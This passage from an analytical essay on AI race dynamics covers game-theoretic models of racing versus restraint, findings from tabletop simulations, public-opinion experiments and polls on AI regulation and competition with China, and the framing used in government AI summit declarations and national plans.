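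Elsewhere they are more optimistic. In their illustrative example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state would hold back if it thought its rival was more than about 11% likely to do the same. They think imperfect inspections would be enough because the payoff from mutual restraint is so much higher than the payoff from racing.

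That conclusion looks too strong if states fear domination as much as Katzke and Futerman assume. In the two-player model with a 20% chance of disaster, a purely defensive state, which gains nothing from winning but considers defeat as bad as extinction, needs to be 67% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the chance of disaster is 50%, it needs to be only 33% sure. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the danger of war makes racing much worse than these figures suggest. Still, their case depends on leaders believing in a high chance of disaster, and a warning that convinces them of only a 5 or 10% chance may not be enough.

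*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by disputing more of the numbers. It presents the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, then argues that advocates underestimate the risks, forget that racing makes a rival more likely to race, and may overestimate the prize. The two-player model leaves out the effect on the rival because it treats p as a fixed belief about what the rival will do.

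### When players choose how careful to be

Real developers decide how careful to be as well as whether to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can skimp on safety to finish first. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance wins, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level.

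The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which game theorists call enmity. For each team, its own safe victory is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 0, the prize is fully shared and nobody cares who wins, while at 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity therefore measures how winner-take-all the prize is relative to the danger.

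*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) restates the result that when two rivals know each other's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore uses its lead to be safer, but the same lead yields less safety when enmity is greater.

On this scale, the August 2026 post's numbers give an enmity of 0.2 when W = 1 and D = 9, because going from defeat to victory is worth 2 and going from disaster to victory is worth 10. When W rises to 3 and D stays at 9, the enmity is 6/12, or 0.5. A leader with a lead of 0.1 would accept a 50% chance of disaster in the race for the smaller prize and an 80% chance for the larger one. If the disaster also became three times worse, the enmity would return to 0.2. If the prize and the danger grow in proportion, they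 therefore cancel in this model too, even though the players now choose the risk themselves.

#### Knowing how far ahead the rival is

*Racing to the precipice* finds that teams can become more dangerous by learning about each other. Two teams that discover they are evenly matched have no lead to give up for safety, so each is tempted to drop its remaining precautions. If they didn't know their relative positions, neither could be sure that reducing safety slightly would decide the race.

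Emery-Xu and colleagues found that whether public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than secrecy depends on how reliably the better performer wins, which they call decisiveness. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the slightest advantage guarantees victory, but research usually involves more luck. With enough luck in the model, public knowledge is safer, because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less and close rivals gain less by cutting corners. More decisive races are usually more dangerous whatever the players know.

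The missile race of the 1950s is an example of the harm that secrecy and boasting can do. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans built faster instead of giving up. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, compared with their own 40.

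The example only partly fits the model. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so it did most of its building after it knew it was ahead. Better information did not end that race, perhaps because the government had other reasons to want missiles. The article's historical cases illustrate the model but can't do much to test it, since the enmity and decisiveness of a past race are largely matters of judgement.

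Early work on the atomic bomb is a more suggestive case. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the uncertainty narrowed, the American government invested heavily and researchers became secretive. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a response to rising decisiveness. The war is an obvious alternative explanation, but it makes sense that people would sacrifice more for a lead once they believed it would decide the outcome.

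Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, shows how powerful that belief could be. In his model, developers choose how few restrictions to put on a technology, and a catastrophe occurs if anyone passes an unknown limit. For two players in his worked example, the chance of a catastrophe is

av / (av + 2v + 4),

where v is the value of winning, compared with a catastrophe that costs 1, and a is a measure of decisiveness. This is the chance in the safest outcome that the players can sustain, provided they stop short of removing every restriction.

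If the gain from winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and decisiveness is 3, the chance of catastrophe is about 7%. Doubling the prize raises that chance to 12%. Raising decisiveness to 30 instead raises it to 42%. Players can therefore behave very recklessly for a prize that they value much less than survival. If Polborn is right, claiming that a lead of a few months would be permanent may do as much harm as exaggerating what the leader would win.

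#### Waiting until the technology is safer

These models leave out time, although a developer can often make a technology safer by waiting until it understands the technology better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), two states choose in each period whether to wait, use a cautious version of a technology, or use the most powerful version they can build. The states' knowledge grows over time, and a state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

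In this model, greater enmity either makes no difference or makes a disaster more likely. Making the technology slightly safer, however, can increase the total risk, because states may then use a version they would otherwise have left alone. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Where the states could settle into either a risky or a cautious pattern of behaviour, these figures assume the cautious one.

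This is some of the clearest theoretical support for warning people about danger. States in the model respond when a technology becomes more dangerous, sometimes enough to reduce the overall risk. Reassuring states can increase that risk if it makes them bolder. Large safety improvements are still worthwhile, because past a certain point any further improvement reduces the overall risk.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a big lead does not always make a race safer. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the one behind is still fairly capable, it may gamble on a dangerous shortcut, so a close race can be safer. They compare the laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to build a healthy American lead and use it to work on safety, since the prize he describes would make China's leaders more desperate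 as they fell behind. The plan would look better if China were so far behind that it couldn't win even by gambling.

### What people did in simulated races

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play governments and technology companies in a race to transform the world with AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Each team could pursue its own victory conditions, and everyone could lose together, so the players faced both a prize and a shared danger.

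Players usually raced. Companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Players stole AI models and secrets in nearly every game. Teams tended to form an American bloc and a Chinese one, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. Players sometimes agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, usually after a government had taken control of its companies or formed partnerships with them. Even then, they found it hard to trust one another, and deception was common.

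The games resemble the two-player model in some ways. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong incentives to compete, and distrust hindered agreements more than a lack of appeal did. However, several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at about the same time, which undermines the assumption that one winner takes everything. The facilitators also came to think that the best outcomes often required agreements guaranteeing each state's autonomy. Such a guarantee would make losing less frightening, so states would need less trust in each other to show restraint.

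The players knew more about AI risk than most politicians do. In 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Another five games took place at effective altruism conferences, and many effective altruists worry about AI risk. If warnings were enough to stop a race, these players should have been among the least likely to race.

But this is weak evidence about real governments. Players lose nothing if a simulated world ends, and many people play a game more aggressively than they would run a country. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the results of players' actions and reported the lessons. They recorded only 17 of the 43 games on the documentation form and otherwise depended heavily on memory. Facilitators also judged how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, so the chance of disaster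 reflected their own views.

The games also had no version with the same rules but only a danger or only a prize, so they can't show what the combination adds. And they don't independently confirm *The Manhattan Trap*, because that paper cites them as evidence that the losing side in a race might attack.

### What the models leave out

#### Leaders' private gains

The leaders of a country or company make its decisions, and they may gain much more from winning than the people they represent. The head of a winning lab could become immensely rich and powerful, and a president could go down in history. At q = 20% and D = 9, a nation with W = 1 should hold back if it trusts its rival enough, but a leader with W = 3 would build regardless of what the rival did.

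Readers of the August 2026 post raised a more personal gain. Superintelligence might produce treatments for ageing, so an older leader could see a fast race as a chance to avoid death. Such a leader also has less to lose personally, with fewer years left if AI is never built. The post's author doubted that government officials thought this way but allowed that the heads of labs might. Promising that AI will end disease could therefore give the people deciding how fast to build it a personal reason to hurry, though most leaders also care about their families and countries, and nobody knows how many would take this gamble.

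#### Disagreement about the danger

The two-player model gives both players the same q, while real estimates of the chance of disaster range from almost nothing to near certainty. Suppose W = 1 and D = 9, and one government thinks the chance is 5% and the other 20%. The first will build even if it trusts the second to hold back. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but should build too once it realises the first will. Convincing only one side of the danger achieves little, and may leave that side worse off if it holds back while the other goes ahead.

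Polborn found a similar problem in his model. The player that values winning most determines how much risk everyone takes, because the others gain nothing from being more careful than the most reckless player. A message that persuades most governments and labs to be cautious could therefore fail if a single government or lab heard only about the prize.

Players can also disagree about who is dangerous. Suppose each thinks it would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster and its rival a 35% chance. If both accepted the average, 20%, for themselves, they could agree to hold back. But each uses 5% for itself, so both see a gain from building alone and the agreement fails. Warnings about careless competitors are particularly likely to produce this pattern, because they raise a listener's estimate of the danger from others without making the listener doubt itself.

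#### More than two players

Restraint usually becomes more fragile as the number of players grows. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that none of them builds is 90% with one rival, 66% with four, and 39% with nine. A level of trust that would be ample between two superpowers could therefore be too low for an industry with many companies.

Researchers disagree about whether adding players makes developers more reckless. In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors, as long as they value winning no more than survival. With more players, removing another restriction is less likely to win a developer the race, but a catastrophe would still kill everyone. In the example with a prize of a tenth and a decisiveness of 30, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 42% with two players to 32% with five.

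*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite result with different assumptions. Its firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same total among more firms leads them to put more of it into speed. Two models with an author in common therefore give opposite results, which is a good reason not to base antitrust policy on either. The later model seems closer to the AI industry, where computing power and skilled researchers are scarce, but a new company may also increase the total by bringing in money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

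Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three work. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win. This is the cancellation effect again, now with enough rivals that no firm expects to stop the race by leaving it.

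A lab leader in that position could sincerely describe AI as a possible catastrophe, want every company to slow down, and still spend billions on going faster. Shared rules would let a company be more careful without falling behind. A company could also commit to a slower, safer approach. In the model, rivals that believe this commitment slow down too, and all the companies can end up better off.

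## How messages about risk, benefit and rivalry change support for regulation

Governments would have to make most of the rules that bind every AI company, and voters have some influence on elected governments. Several research teams have tested how people respond to warnings about AI, promises of its benefits and talk of a race with China. Warnings tend to make people slightly more supportive of regulation or less supportive of racing, and promises may do the opposite. But most of the experiments tested each kind of message separately, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to hearing about the danger and the prize together.

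### Messages about a race with China

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published an early experiment on the race narrative, which they described in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All of their 2,000 respondents, who were American adults, read that an "AI arms race" was beginning and that the United States and China were investing billions in AI for surveillance, weapons and propaganda. About 500 people read nothing more. The others each read one of these messages as well:

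- Nationalist: some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China, whose programme a leaked official memo compared to the Manhattan Project.
- War risk: the two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they cannot control, and Elon Musk considers national competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war.
- Common humanity: the two countries may rush to deploy military AI that they cannot control, and Stephen Hawking warned that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also thought that researchers could create it for the good of the world.

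Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table shows the share of people who agreed and the average scores, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The averages come from the answers in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* and leave out people who said they didn't know.

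| Extra message | Agree: invest in military AI | Average score | Agree: cooperate with China | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 0.62 | 49% | 0.55 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 0.54 | 46% | 0.44 |
| War risk | 46% | 0.43 | 50% | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 0.61 | 51% | 0.60 |

Only the war-risk message had a clear effect, which was to reduce support for military investment. Disagreement with such investment rose from 14% to 20%, while agreement fell by three percentage points. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27% reduction in support. This can't mean 27 percentage points, given the small fall in agreement, or 0.27 points on the scale, because the average fell by 0.19. It is probably the relative fall in the average score, which is about 31% on the figures above. That percentage is less informative than the change in disagreement because it depends on where the scale starts. Scoring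 the same answers from 1 to 5 would have produced a fall of about 5%.

The nationalist message did not increase support for military investment, which is mildly reassuring for people who worry about the race narrative. But the comparison group had also just read that an arms race was under way, so the experiment measured the effect of further arguments on people who had already heard about a race, not the effect of hearing about one.

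The common-humanity message is the closest that any of these experiments came to dual framing with a shared prize. It contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents as the war-risk message, but support for military investment was almost the same as with no message. Hawking's hopeful remark may have cancelled the effect of the warning. Other differences between the messages could also explain the result, since they quoted different people, and Musk blamed national competition specifically while Hawking was talking about AI in general. The gap between the two groups is also only just statistically significant.

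Many respondents saw no conflict between competing with China and cooperating with it. The correlation between support for military investment and support for cooperation was only −0.05, so a person's view on one barely predicted their view on the other. A poll that asks about only one of these policies can therefore mislead readers about what people want.

### Warnings about catastrophe and present harms

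The argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does was largely guesswork until Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A comparison group read no headlines.

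The researchers asked people how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Headlines about existential risk modestly raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. Both experiments had large samples.

The same headlines about existential risk did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the larger third experiment found no such effect. In the first experiment, the headlines increased concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm. People considered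 immediate harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they read.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which a person who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about biased software. It is weaker evidence against Natasha Lennard's version, which concerns how journalists, campaigners and politicians spend their time. Newspapers have limited pages and legislatures have limited sitting days, even if readers can worry about both problems. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI governance and about signing a petition for responsible AI, but their article reports only how people perceived the risks, so it does not show whether the extra fear of catastrophe made anyone want more regulation.

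People who already consider AI risky tend to want more regulation. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in a nationally representative 2023 survey of Americans that perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI down and for banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. The link between perceived risk and support for restrictions is only a correlation, and people who dislike AI for other reasons may both rate it as risky and want to ban it. But Bullock and colleagues also describe an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which a message about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology.

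Messages about jobs also did well in a test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to talk about familiar harms. Among 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers take extinction risk seriously themselves, so the result is hard to attribute to wishful thinking. However, the test measured potential to mobilise people, and a theme that does this may not make them support the rules that would prevent a catastrophe.

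The same researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Men and richer people were more optimistic. Trippenbach and colleagues think many people see AI as part of an economic system that already isn't working for them. If so, a promise that everyone will share AI's benefits may be least convincing to the people who most need them.

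### Promises about AI's benefits

Researchers have studied messages about benefits less than warnings. One of the better experiments concerns AI's effects on the environment, a topic far from superintelligence but one that also involves both benefits and harms. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could save energy, for example by making buildings more efficient, and others read that it consumes as much energy as whole countries. Within each group, half received the message from a scientist and half from a journalist. A comparison group received no message.

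The messages had large effects on people's beliefs but much smaller effects on their views on regulation. On a scale from −100 to +100, the positive message made people about 21 points more optimistic about AI's effect on the environment, and the negative message made them 29 points more pessimistic. Without a message, average support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies was about 42 on the same kind of scale. The negative message raised it by 5.4 points, and the positive one lowered it by 4.2.

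According to the paper's summary, positive messages reduced support for regulation, but the overall reduction was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It was significant only when the message came from a journalist. The negative message increased support, and this effect was significant overall. A cautious reading is that warnings increased support slightly and promises may have reduced it by a similar amount.

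The positive message raised support for spending more than it lowered support for regulation. It raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by about 15 points, while the negative message lowered it by 6. The researchers suggest this is partly because the positive message was about energy use in buildings, which the subsidy targets. If a similar pattern held at a larger scale, voters who heard about both the danger and the promise of AI might accept some safety rules and still want their government to spend heavily on it. That would worry people who think dual framing speeds up the AI race.

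Brodeur and colleagues found that people felt less informed about AI and the environment after reading either message. They suggest that participants had not previously reconciled the two stories about AI's energy use. Their experiment didn't test a message containing both stories, so it can't show whether people who read them together would have averaged them, believed the more frightening one, or given up on the question.

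### A choice between safety and innovation

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to choose between policies instead of trying to change their minds. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare pairs of proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices. A proposal could aim at safety or innovation, rely on government or on the companies themselves, and operate nationally or internationally.

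People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44% of the time, a 12-point advantage for safety. The proposals' other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was stronger among people who considered AI riskier and weaker among people with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs. The weaker preference in that group could matter because most politicians and their advisers belong to it.

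The results from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are less encouraging for safety coordination. The preference for safety was strong in the United States, but in China it was small enough to be due to chance. Respondents in most of the other countries preferred international to national regulation, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Support for safety therefore doesn't necessarily mean support for an international agreement, especially in the United States and China, whose agreement would matter most.

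Before choosing rules for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, every participant in the experiment read a balanced account of the benefits and risks. Participants still favoured safety, which suggests that a balanced message doesn't eliminate public support for caution. But since nobody read only about the risks or only about the benefits, the experiment could not measure the effect of combining them. The benefits described were also modest, such as relief from repetitive work, and innovation is a much smaller prize than lasting dominance over a rival.

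### The experiment that nobody seems to have run

No single published experiment appears to vary all three kinds of message, about risk, benefit and rivalry. Researchers have therefore hardly tested the effects of presenting AI as both a danger and a prize, although people on every side of the argument make confident claims about those effects.

Suppose a warning by itself raises support for a treaty by 10 percentage points and a promise by itself lowers it by 4. If the effects add up, people who hear both should be 6 points more supportive than people who hear neither. If they are only 1 point more supportive, the promise has weakened the warning by a further 5 points. Statisticians call this extra effect an interaction, and experiments that test each message separately can't measure it.

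A suitable experiment would randomly assign each person one of 12 short articles. Each article would either mention the danger of losing control of AI or leave it out. It would describe no prize, a prize that everyone shares, or a lasting advantage for whoever builds advanced AI first. It would also either name China as a competitor or mention no competitor. The articles would need to be equally long and quote the same person, to avoid the problem with Musk and Hawking.

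After people read the articles, researchers would have to ask separately about safety rules at home and a crash programme to beat China, since somebody might support both. They should also ask about support for a treaty with China that included inspections, and how likely China would be to keep it. In the two-player model of the AI race, this last belief can determine whether restraint makes sense. When Zhang and Dafoe asked a loosely related question, Americans on average saw a 48% chance that the United States and China could cooperate on making AI safe and aligned with human values.

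Detecting an interaction takes a large sample. If answers varied about as much as they did in the 2019 experiment, researchers would need about 6,800 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 points on the same scale, roughly the size of that experiment's one clear effect. They would need about 13,500 to measure the interaction separately among people who read about China. Samples this large are realistic, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people and Lundgren and Tallberg more than 14,000.

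Even this experiment would measure only what people think a few minutes after reading an article. It would be more useful if researchers questioned the same people again several weeks later and ran a version in China. They would also learn a lot from surveying a smaller sample of officials, who may respond to the promise of military advantage quite differently from voters.

### Polls about safety and beating China

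Without such an experiment, people on both sides quote polls. A poll can show what people choose when given a trade-off, but their answer depends heavily on how the pollster describes it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on attitudes to AI, mostly from North America and Europe, and warned that results vary a lot with question wording, choice of participants and timing.

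The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is unusually helpful here because the institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. It surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, with these results:

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
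| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing by the government | 59% | 23% |

Oversight won by a wide margin in every question, so the result doesn't depend on how one of them was worded. Still, the largest majority came from a question that made regulation look especially attractive. Respondents chose between standards that would stop AI from helping to create bioweapons or escaping human control, and leaving responsibility for illegal activity entirely with users. Few people would choose the second option as worded, and many who worry about overregulation would reject it too.

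Support for a policy can depend more on the alternative than on the policy. When the institute asked voters to choose between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% did. A campaigner or company could cite just one of these figures to claim that most Americans, or hardly any, want to stop advanced AI.

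Questions that mention China usually produce closer results. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow countries like China to take the lead. Limited regulation seemed riskier to 43%, and strict regulation to 33%. That 10-point lead compares with a 70-point lead in the institute's question about mandatory standards. The questions also differed in almost every other way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning China.

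A survey by another polling company, Change Research, found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes the survey, which covered 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Republicans were less enthusiastic than other voters, but more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey by the same company, a majority had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI development.

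Those answers are compatible, and they help explain why RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives a very different impression. RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37% answered 10 and another 35% answered between 6 and 9. RAND concluded that the public appears to consider winning the race a top national priority. But the question didn't ask respondents to give up anything for the lead, so they could call it important without choosing it over other things they valued. Change Research's voters also wanted the lead, but not if it meant weaker rules.

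RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI considered American leadership more important but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND interprets this to mean that familiarity makes people value the opportunities of AI, while fear of China comes from general attitudes towards the country. If so, messages about the prize and messages about the rival may appeal to people for different reasons, which is another argument for testing them separately.

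Pollsters who ask about losing the lead in AI also assume that respondents think the United States has one. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults in June which country was more advanced in AI, only 12% named the United States, while 36% named China, 18% considered the two equal and a third weren't sure. People who think China is already ahead may feel that the United States has little to lose from stricter rules, or that it has no time for them. A pollster who first told people that the United States was ahead could therefore get different answers to the same question.

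#### Who paid for the poll

*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported a poll in which protections against AI were more popular than leading China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned the poll. The finding may well be true, but it suits people whose work AI threatens, and a sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything by choosing what to ask and which results to publicise.

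In *Views of AI and Data Centers*, Navigator Research gave people an argument for building more data centres to create jobs and compete with China, then tested replies to it. A reply that accepted more building as long as technology companies paid their fair share had a net score of +44. One that called for slowing or stopping construction and attacked billionaires had a net score of +4. Both replies were critical of unrestricted building, so a sponsor could have reported either score as the public's response to the argument about China.

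However, organisations with very different interests agree that most Americans want more regulation. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to deal with AI regulation. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. The direction of opinion is therefore fairly certain, but it is much less certain how strong that opinion is or how much support would remain after an effective argument about China.

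#### Rules at home and agreements abroad

People can support both domestic safety rules and measures against a rival. In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, between 60% and 66% of likely voters supported each of three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips or the equipment for making them. In the institute's June survey, Republicans were keener than Democrats on testing AI for national security (65% to 56%), but the two parties were equally keen on mandatory safety testing. Talking about rivals may therefore persuade some conservatives who would otherwise be unenthusiastic about regulation, but mostly to support regulation aimed at the rival.

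There is much less evidence about support for agreements with China. In the June survey, 55% supported coordinating safety standards with America's allies, not China. In the 2019 experiment, about half of Americans supported cooperation with China, whichever message they read, but American opinion of both AI and China may have changed a good deal since then. Polls that show large majorities for regulation are therefore a poor guide to whether voters would accept a bargain with China that also restricted the United States.

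### From opinions to votes

Politicians can safely ignore what a majority thinks about an issue if that majority votes on other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Only about 2% did both, so almost everyone who thought extinction was likely gave priority to something else.

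The title is a little unfair to these voters. A person can fear extinction and still vote on the cost of rent, particularly if neither candidate has a plan to prevent extinction. But the result does fit the argument by Trippenbach and his colleagues that worrying about a catastrophe is very different from acting on that worry. It also suggests a limit to what better warnings could achieve. Persuading another 10% of the public that AI is dangerous might change few votes if they behaved like the 27% who already think so.

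Neither party also had a clear advantage on AI before the 2026 midterm elections. In an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters (2026), 51% thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% preferred Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. Voters who cared about AI therefore had no simple way to express that concern by choosing a party.

In June, 74% of voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute thought AI would become a more important political issue. But both polls were taken months before the November election, so neither can show whether AI changed how anyone voted.

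Legislators may be open to a wider range of messages than voters are. In late 2021, Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information and others just described the think tank (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). The researchers recorded who clicked on the links, registered for a webinar about AI or attended it.

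Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to respond than those who received only the description, and expert information worked about equally well. The email's topic made little difference. Legislators in both parties showed no more interest in a story about growing competition between the United States and China than in one about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

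The experiment is valuable because it tested real politicians without their knowledge. But opening a fact sheet doesn't commit a legislator to anything, and the researchers sent their emails a year before ChatGPT made AI a major political subject. State legislators also don't handle defense or treaties, and officials who do may be much more interested in a story about China than in one about a wrongful arrest.

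## What governments have done with the two halves of the message

Officials who handle defence and treaties have talked about AI as both a danger and a prize since at least 2023, but governments have acted more forcefully on the prize. They have mostly dealt with AI's dangers in non-binding joint statements. To win its benefits, or keep them from a rival, they have spent money, restricted trade and told their agencies to hurry.

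### Summit statements and national plans

At a summit hosted by Britain in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through deliberate misuse or because the systems might not do what people intended. They also hoped that AI would improve health care, education and science, including in developing countries, and did not name any rival.

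This is dual framing with a shared prize, much like OpenAI's Charter, and it shows that rivals can sign the same warning when it is paired with benefits for everyone. But they promised only to study the risks together, write policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again. None of them had to slow down, admit inspectors or share anything.

The emphasis had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025. In the summit statement, governments gave priority to access, innovation, jobs and sustainability (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They praised the earlier work on safety, but the only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was the risk to information integrity. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

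Britain and the United States refused for different reasons. The British government seems to have wanted more about danger, as it complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. The United States seems to have wanted less regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning to the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry".

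India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The British had called theirs the AI Safety Summit, and the French had called theirs the AI Action Summit. The New Delhi declaration was mainly about spreading AI's benefits, but it also covered voluntary work on making AI secure and trustworthy. The United States and China both endorsed it.

The US government's own plans describe a very different prize. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, promises "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" all at once, and calls this potential "ours to seize, or to lose". The plan also covers some dangers. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that it proposes investing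 in understanding and controlling AI systems, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in high-stakes national security work. This reasoning treats unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI rather than a reason to delay building it.

Three days after the American plan came out, the Chinese government presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan described AI as a potential public good for the whole world and said it brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI.

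At home, Chinese officials wrote more about using AI. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Transformer points out that the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government said only that it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

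| Text | Danger | Prize | Rival | Binding measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from misuse or poorly controlled AI | Shared: wellbeing, peace, prosperity | None | None |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Unreliable information, inequality, energy use | Shared: access, growth, development | None | None |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Unpredictable systems, cyberattacks, biological weapons | Winner-take-all: global dominance | China | Orders to federal agencies on data centres, AI exports and purchasing |
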